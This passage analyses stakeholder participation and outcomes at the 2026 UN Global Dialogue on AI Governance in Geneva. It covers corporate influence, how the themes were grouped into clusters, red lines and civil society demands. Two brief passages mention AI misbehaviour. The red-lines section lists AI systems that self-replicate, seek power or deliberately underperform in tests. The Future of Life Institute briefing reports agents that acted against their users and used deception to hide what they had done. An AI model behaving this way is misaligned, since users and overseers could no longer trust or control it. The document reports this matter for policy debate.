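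Critics of unstructured participation worry first that money buys access. The evidence for this from Geneva is suggestive at most. Microsoft was the "Diamond Sponsor" of ITU's AI for Good summit in 2025, according to ITU, and a year later its president had a Dialogue keynote and a seat on the Commission. However, Microsoft is one of the world's largest AI companies and would have been an obvious choice even without the sponsorship. No company was among the four outside contributors to the Dialogue's travel support.

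Companies can also gain influence through government contracts. Luisa Franco Machado, who runs the youth non-profit Equilabs, told the first day's plenary that public institutions keep signing multimillion-dollar deals with the companies they are supposed to regulate. A government that depends on a company's technology in its schools or offices has something to lose if it regulates that company strictly.

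The other worry is that people will assume companies are accountable because they take part. After Smith agreed in his keynote that governance had fallen behind, for example, the moderator thanked him, and nobody on stage asked whether Microsoft would sign the child safety pledge. Later in the same session, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that the Dialogue had to move beyond the futures that a few companies and investors want, and should have "clear accountability" for its outcomes.

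### *Tech at the Table*

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table*, published on 16 September 2026, is the most developed proposal for dealing with both worries. In it, Joris de Mooij, Thibault Camelli, Anda Bologa and Nur Laiq argue that companies already take part in international AI governance, but that nobody has defined who participates, why, how organizers use their input or what accountability follows. They surveyed 32 private-sector actors about uneven engagement, fragmented requirements and the difficulty of turning governance expectations into internal practice.

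A plurality of respondents thought that stronger mandatory accountability mechanisms would improve outcomes for both their own organizations and the public. A company that already spends money on safety has a reason to want a binding rule, because it loses out to competitors that don't, and the rule would make them all pay. Tallinn's point about competitive pressure suggests the same motive.

The result calls for caution because a plurality is only the most common answer and can be well below half. Even a random sample of 32 would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, and companies that answer a survey on this subject are probably more interested in governance than most. The paper acknowledges that its sample cannot establish the position of the private sector as a whole. It concludes only that people should stop assuming that business uniformly opposes regulation.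 The survey supports that conclusion but does not show that the largest developers want binding rules.

The paper proposes three design principles. Under role-based participation, a company takes part because it has a particular job to do. Under independently assessable reporting, it reports in a form that outsiders can check. Under structural accountability, its obligations are part of the arrangement from the start and do not depend on goodwill.

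Khan's role as co-chair of Cluster 1 was the most clearly defined job that a company held in Geneva, and it came close to role-based participation. But Khan also introduced himself "as a builder" with a decade of experience of AI in dozens of languages, and his report to the plenary favoured local-language models working alongside the most advanced ones. This may be exactly what participants said, but it is also close to his own field. A stricter definition of the role would have required him to separate the group's conclusions from his company's views. Linda Bonyo, who co-chaired Cluster 4, made a similar distinction unprompted when she called one proposal "my personal view".

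Outsiders can check Khan's report against the UN's transcript of the session, but they learn little about Yellow.ai from doing so. Khan told the plenary that AI's outcomes, including its footprint in training and use, needed to be measured honestly. Under the reporting principle, Yellow.ai would publish these measurements for its own products in enough detail for an independent expert to test them.

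Structural accountability would need the most new procedures. The organizers could make the reporting duty a condition of the role, ask for the results before the New York meeting and refuse another official role to any company that did not provide them. Smaller companies have fewer staff to write reports, so they might leave the official roles to large companies such as Microsoft. Williams and Cha could avoid that by asking more of larger developers, starting with any that want to give a keynote.

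## Did outside input change what the Dialogue discussed?

Organizations and individuals could send written proposals whether or not they went to Geneva. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of the research organization Digital Futures Lab report that civil society sent more of the 1,532 submissions than any other group, and that more than half of the total came from Asia and Africa. They find this regional spread striking, but the two continents have more than three quarters of the world's people, so they may still have sent less than their share relative to population.

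The submission form listed the seven themes of resolution 79/325 and asked respondents to choose up to four. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high.

The split may be smaller than it sounds. ITU gave no percentages, and a tick on a form doesn't show how much a respondent cares about a theme. Respondents could also choose both, as the technology trade association CCIA (2026) did. The Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, asked the Dialogue in its *GSA Written submission to the UNGD* (2026) to find ways of financing capacity-building, and suggested building on the Global Fund on AI, a proposal already under way in the UN.

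In more than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, respondents asked for the process to continue after July. ITU presented this as an area of consensus, but the Co-Chairs did not need to act on it because the General Assembly had already made the Dialogue annual.

### How seven themes became four clusters

López and Tammsaar proposed the four clusters before they had all the written submissions. Their draft note was public by 16 April, two weeks before the UN's stated closing date for submissions, 30 April. *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an IISD news item about the call, already lists the first two clusters under almost the same titles they had in Geneva.

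The Centre for Communication Governance and Global Network Initiative (2026) noted in their joint submission that the draft had come out after the form, but they still supported the clusters. According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing Transregional Partnerships in Challenging Times*, the Co-Chairs told a meeting of experts that the draft had been well received. This helps explain why they kept its structure.

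The written submissions can therefore have had little influence on the choice of clusters, though they may have shaped the questions within each one. Stakeholders also had earlier chances to speak, including a consultation in March. In its FAQ, the UN describes the clusters as "based on feedback from Member States" in one answer and also credits consultations with stakeholders in another.

Stakeholders disagreed about how to group the themes. CCIA proposed three groups and put human rights and transparency in one called "AI Safety". The Co-Chairs gave human rights its own cluster, so digital rights organizations got a three-hour discussion of their main subject.

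The resolution's seventh theme (open-source software, open data and open AI models) does not appear in any cluster title. Orbicom (2026), a network of UNESCO university chairs, had listed open technology among its four priorities. No session had to focus on the theme, but speakers could still raise it, and the UN mentions open models among the topics of the 59 side events.

### What the Co-Chairs listed as common ground

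López and Tammsaar published their 18-page Summary on 8 September. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which appear in full in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

1. AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them requires investment and cooperation.
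3. Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
4. Nobody can govern AI alone, so international cooperation and the involvement of stakeholders must grow.

The table follows the seven themes from the resolution to this list.

| Theme in the resolution | Cluster in Geneva | Area of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and other implications | 1 | First |
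| Capacity-building | 2 | First and second |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | 3 | None |
| Interoperability of governance approaches | 3 | Fourth |
| Human rights | 4 | Third |
| Transparency, accountability and human oversight | 4 | None |
| Open-source software, open data and open models | None | None |

Capacity-building, the governments' first choice, appears in two of the four areas. Safety, the first choice of most other groups, has no area of its own, although the first area mentions risks, and protecting children is partly a safety matter. CADE identifies similar recurring themes across the whole Summary: AI divides, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation.

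The Co-Chairs' areas of convergence are points on which they saw positions coming together. Positions on safety were far apart, so its absence does not show that the Co-Chairs ignored it. The United States wanted voluntary cooperation with developers, while Costa Rica's minister wanted independent tests before release. The absence of transparency and human oversight is harder to explain. Both ranked high in the submissions, and the UN reports that panellists in the closing multistakeholder plenary also stressed them.

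Child protection was not one of the seven themes, but it became one of the most prominent points in the Summary, as Joris de Mooij observes in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Guterres had made it the subject of a pledge for companies, and the G7 had already agreed on measures against AI-generated child abuse material, according to Tanner and colleagues. Many NGOs also care about it, but with support from the Secretary-General and several large governments, it would probably have been included even without the NGOs.

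The phrase about building capacity and "not access alone" presents the same difficulty. In their joint assessment, the five civil society coalitions had asked for support that would let countries govern their own data as well as use AI products. Of all the stakeholder demands, this one most closely matches the list. But developing countries wanted much the same thing, so nobody can tell who persuaded the Co-Chairs.

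### Red lines

Campaigners use the term "red lines" for agreed prohibitions on certain uses or behaviours of AI. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* describes a September 2025 statement that called for them but did not specify what to prohibit. An earlier statement, with many of the same signatories, named AI systems that copy themselves, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own or deliberately underperform in tests.

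According to the Global Network Initiative, the five coalitions wanted the Summary to include a different list: biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that enables lethal force or selects targets without meaningful human control, and AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain. Most of these are things that people do with AI, whereas the earlier statement concerned what AI systems might do by themselves.

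In Geneva, Guterres made red lines one of his four priorities, alongside safety, capacity and transparency, according to IISD. At the MAP-AI meeting the next day, participants pressed for agreed red lines and for a duty on developers to keep their systems controllable, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*.

None of this put red lines among the areas of convergence. The coalitions argued that they were asking for nothing new because a 2024 General Assembly resolution had already accepted the principle. That resolution calls on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it doesn't list those systems, and states would find it hard to agree on a list. Some of what the coalitions and Orbicom wanted, including a ban on autonomous weapons, also falls largely outside the Dialogue because the resolution excludes military uses.

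### What AI safety organizations asked for

The Future of Life Institute prepared a briefing for government delegations, the *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which is arranged by cluster, with safety first. It covers 44 documented cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved deception to hide what the agent had done. It also covers fake sexual images of children and the share of AI computing power that five American companies own. The institute made no policy demands in it and did not comment on who could attend or speak.

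The Centre for Future Generations' *CFG submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* is more of a challenge to the agenda. The think tank wanted all seven themes to address a single question: how much autonomy does each AI system have in relation to its users, and does anyone govern that autonomy? It proposed this because it thought the power of technology companies and the rivalry between the United States and China had the same underlying problem, that people are handing decisions to opaque systems in ways that are hard to reverse. The Co-Chairs kept the themes divided by subject, which was easier to organize and gave every delegation something to talk about, but separated questions that the think tank wanted governments to consider together.

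Some of the most specific discussion of extreme risk was due to take place elsewhere in the city. On the Dialogue's first afternoon, the Red Cross federation was to co-host the launch of a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, according to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026). Because the two programmes overlapped, delegates had to choose between them. The launch's organizers planned to discuss what AI governance could learn from arms control, the landmine ban and the protection of the ozone layer.

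The safety cluster's two co-chairs, Rebecca Finlay and the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora, give the fullest judgment from inside the cluster in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). They call Geneva "an important first step". They want new systems tested independently against agreed thresholds before release, safety protocols published and incidents monitored. They also want the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing frameworks, such as the OECD principles and the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024.

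The co-chairs ask for a dedicated trust fund, like the one for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that would help governments, researchers and civil society groups with little money to attend. They had an interest in presenting the meeting as a success, so their requests are more informative than their praise.

There is otherwise little evidence of how AI safety organizations judged the Dialogue's openness. The Future of Life Institute seems to take an interest in participation. According to notes by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026), former Irish president Mary Robinson cited the institute's project with MAP-AI as an example of the multistakeholder approach. But that does not mean the institute joined the complaints that MAP-AI and the other coalitions published.

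### Researchers as stakeholders and as scientific advisers

At the March consultation, Tim Davies spoke for the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS), a community of researchers who work on giving the public a say in AI. According to his notes, *Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, he proposed a "Citizens Track" that would link the Dialogue to public deliberation in many countries. The Dialogue would consider research on public attitudes alongside the scientific evidence, have people affected by AI at the meeting, and produce questions for citizens to discuss before the next Dialogue.

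The proposed Citizens Track was more practical than most calls for inclusion. Davies's organization, Connected by Data, had already tried part of the idea in 2023, when it selected a small group of citizens by lot to follow the AI Safety Summit in Britain. PAIRS repeated the case for public involvement in its written *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026). The UN's description of the official programme includes plenaries, cluster discussions and a presentation by scientists, but no Citizens Track. The organizers had less than four months after the consultation to create one, so the New York meeting is a fairer test of whether they want it.

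The Scientific Panel gave researchers a much stronger position than written submissions did. Its members presented their preliminary report to the whole meeting, while no written submission had a comparable audience. The panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to ITU, its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call and independent review.

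Some NGOs saw their own arguments in the Panel's report. WITNESS had warned since 2018 that AI could damage people's shared sense of reality, and Mahsa Alimardani, who works there, was pleased to find that idea in the report. But she added, in a comment published in *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026), that "naming harms is not the same as governing them". The coalitions then cited the Panel when they asked for a working group on the authenticity of online content. The Panel may have reached its view independently, but its report gave the NGOs a source that governments would find harder to dismiss.

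The Panel's independence therefore matters. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs it with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told UN News (2026) that the report "provides independent science, drawn from every region". ITU describes the members as independent of any government, company or institution. That is formally true, but the members from Google DeepMind and Microsoft still depend on those companies for their salaries. Two members out of 40 cannot control a report, and company employees know things that outsiders do not. Clear disclosure of interests is still needed, especially when the Panel assesses its members' employers.

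The Panel also has no structured way to influence what happens after its presentation. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a formal channel from the Panel into the talks before May 2027, because scientists and diplomats now work separately. Stakeholders have no channel to the Panel either, since the negotiators dropped the requirement that the Co-Chairs pass participants' suggestions to it.

### The coalitions' other demands

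The five coalitions published their assessment on 31 July, more than five weeks before the Summary, and made specific requests for what the Co-Chairs should write. They wanted a precautionary approach to become the baseline for developing and deploying AI. They also asked the Co-Chairs to state that international law already applies to how companies design, sell and use AI, and to support human rights assessments before harm occurs.

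Some of their demands to governments were more technical:

- **Training data:** developers should be open about the material they use to train models as well as about what the models produce.
- **Performance:** AI in hospitals, courts and welfare systems should meet mandatory minimum standards for different groups of people.
- **Environment:** companies should assess and publish the effects of the whole supply chain, including mining and energy use, in a form that allows comparison between countries.
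- **Remedies:** people should be able to challenge AI decisions within a clear time limit, with an identifiable person or body accountable for the result.

The Co-Chairs' third area of convergence covers human rights in general terms but includes none of these mechanisms. The four areas also leave out the precautionary approach and the environmental footprint, although Guterres had also pressed companies on the footprint. All governments can easily support human rights as a principle, but mandatory assessments would require laws, inspectors and a willingness to delay products.

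### Whether governments agreed even on human rights

Even the general principle had less support in the speeches than the Summary might suggest. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns compared statements from Geneva. They found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in those of Japan, Türkiye, a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building, or the Group of 77 and China. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to AI grounded in human rights law.

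The three scholars conclude that a human rights-based approach divides governments, but the omissions are not strong enough evidence for that conclusion. Speakers leave many things they support out of a short speech, and Japan's silence probably reflects a choice of subject more than opposition. The statement of the Group of 77 and China is stronger evidence because the whole bloc had to decide together what to include.

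If governments do disagree about human rights, stakeholders may be part of the reason it appears among the areas of convergence. The lack of negotiation may be another reason, since no bloc could insist on removing human rights from the list. The scholars see universal access to AI as the theme most likely to produce commitments, because it recurred across the statements and fits the UN's work on development.

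Critics disagree about how much attention that theme received. Komaitis thought that developing countries' concerns about infrastructure and economic exclusion were politely acknowledged but remained separate from the main debate. Aneja and Gupta objected that the organizers treated access to AI as desirable in itself and placed opportunities and divides ahead of safety and rights. The Summary fits Aneja and Gupta's account better, though Komaitis wrote before it came out. But many of the governments asking for access represent the people Aneja and Gupta worry about, and those governments do not regard access as a distraction.

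### The missing path from input to outcome

Aneja and Gupta's main complaint is that evidence from civil society and affected communities remains an input to a process whose terms senior officials set. They want formal pathways for that evidence to shape the Dialogue's priorities and findings. Under the official description of Cluster 1 in the United Nations record, for example, discussions would produce possible actions only "for consideration in the Co-Chairs' summary".

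Aneja and Gupta propose recurring regional meetings between Dialogues, with the money and authority to influence the agenda. López's praise for the regional consultations supports this, but recurring meetings would cost more than a single annual event, and the Dialogue has no budget.

The organizers reply that the Dialogue should be judged over several years. The UN says formal negotiation would constrain countries that can now take part on an equal footing. It describes the aim as "cumulative", with each meeting building shared understanding that can inform later decisions. It sees the Geneva meeting as a foundation for deeper work in 2027, not an attempt to settle every dispute.

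This argument has some merit. A negotiation over red lines in July would probably have produced either no text or a very weak one, and small delegations would have struggled to follow the drafting. But Aneja and Gupta's proposal for formal pathways does not require states to negotiate. The Co-Chairs could still explain which submissions led to which parts of the agenda.

Whether progress accumulates also depends on where the next talks begin. If Williams and Cha use the four areas of convergence as the starting point for their consultations with states, capacity-building and child protection will be on the agenda from the first day, but a government will have to raise red lines and testing before release.
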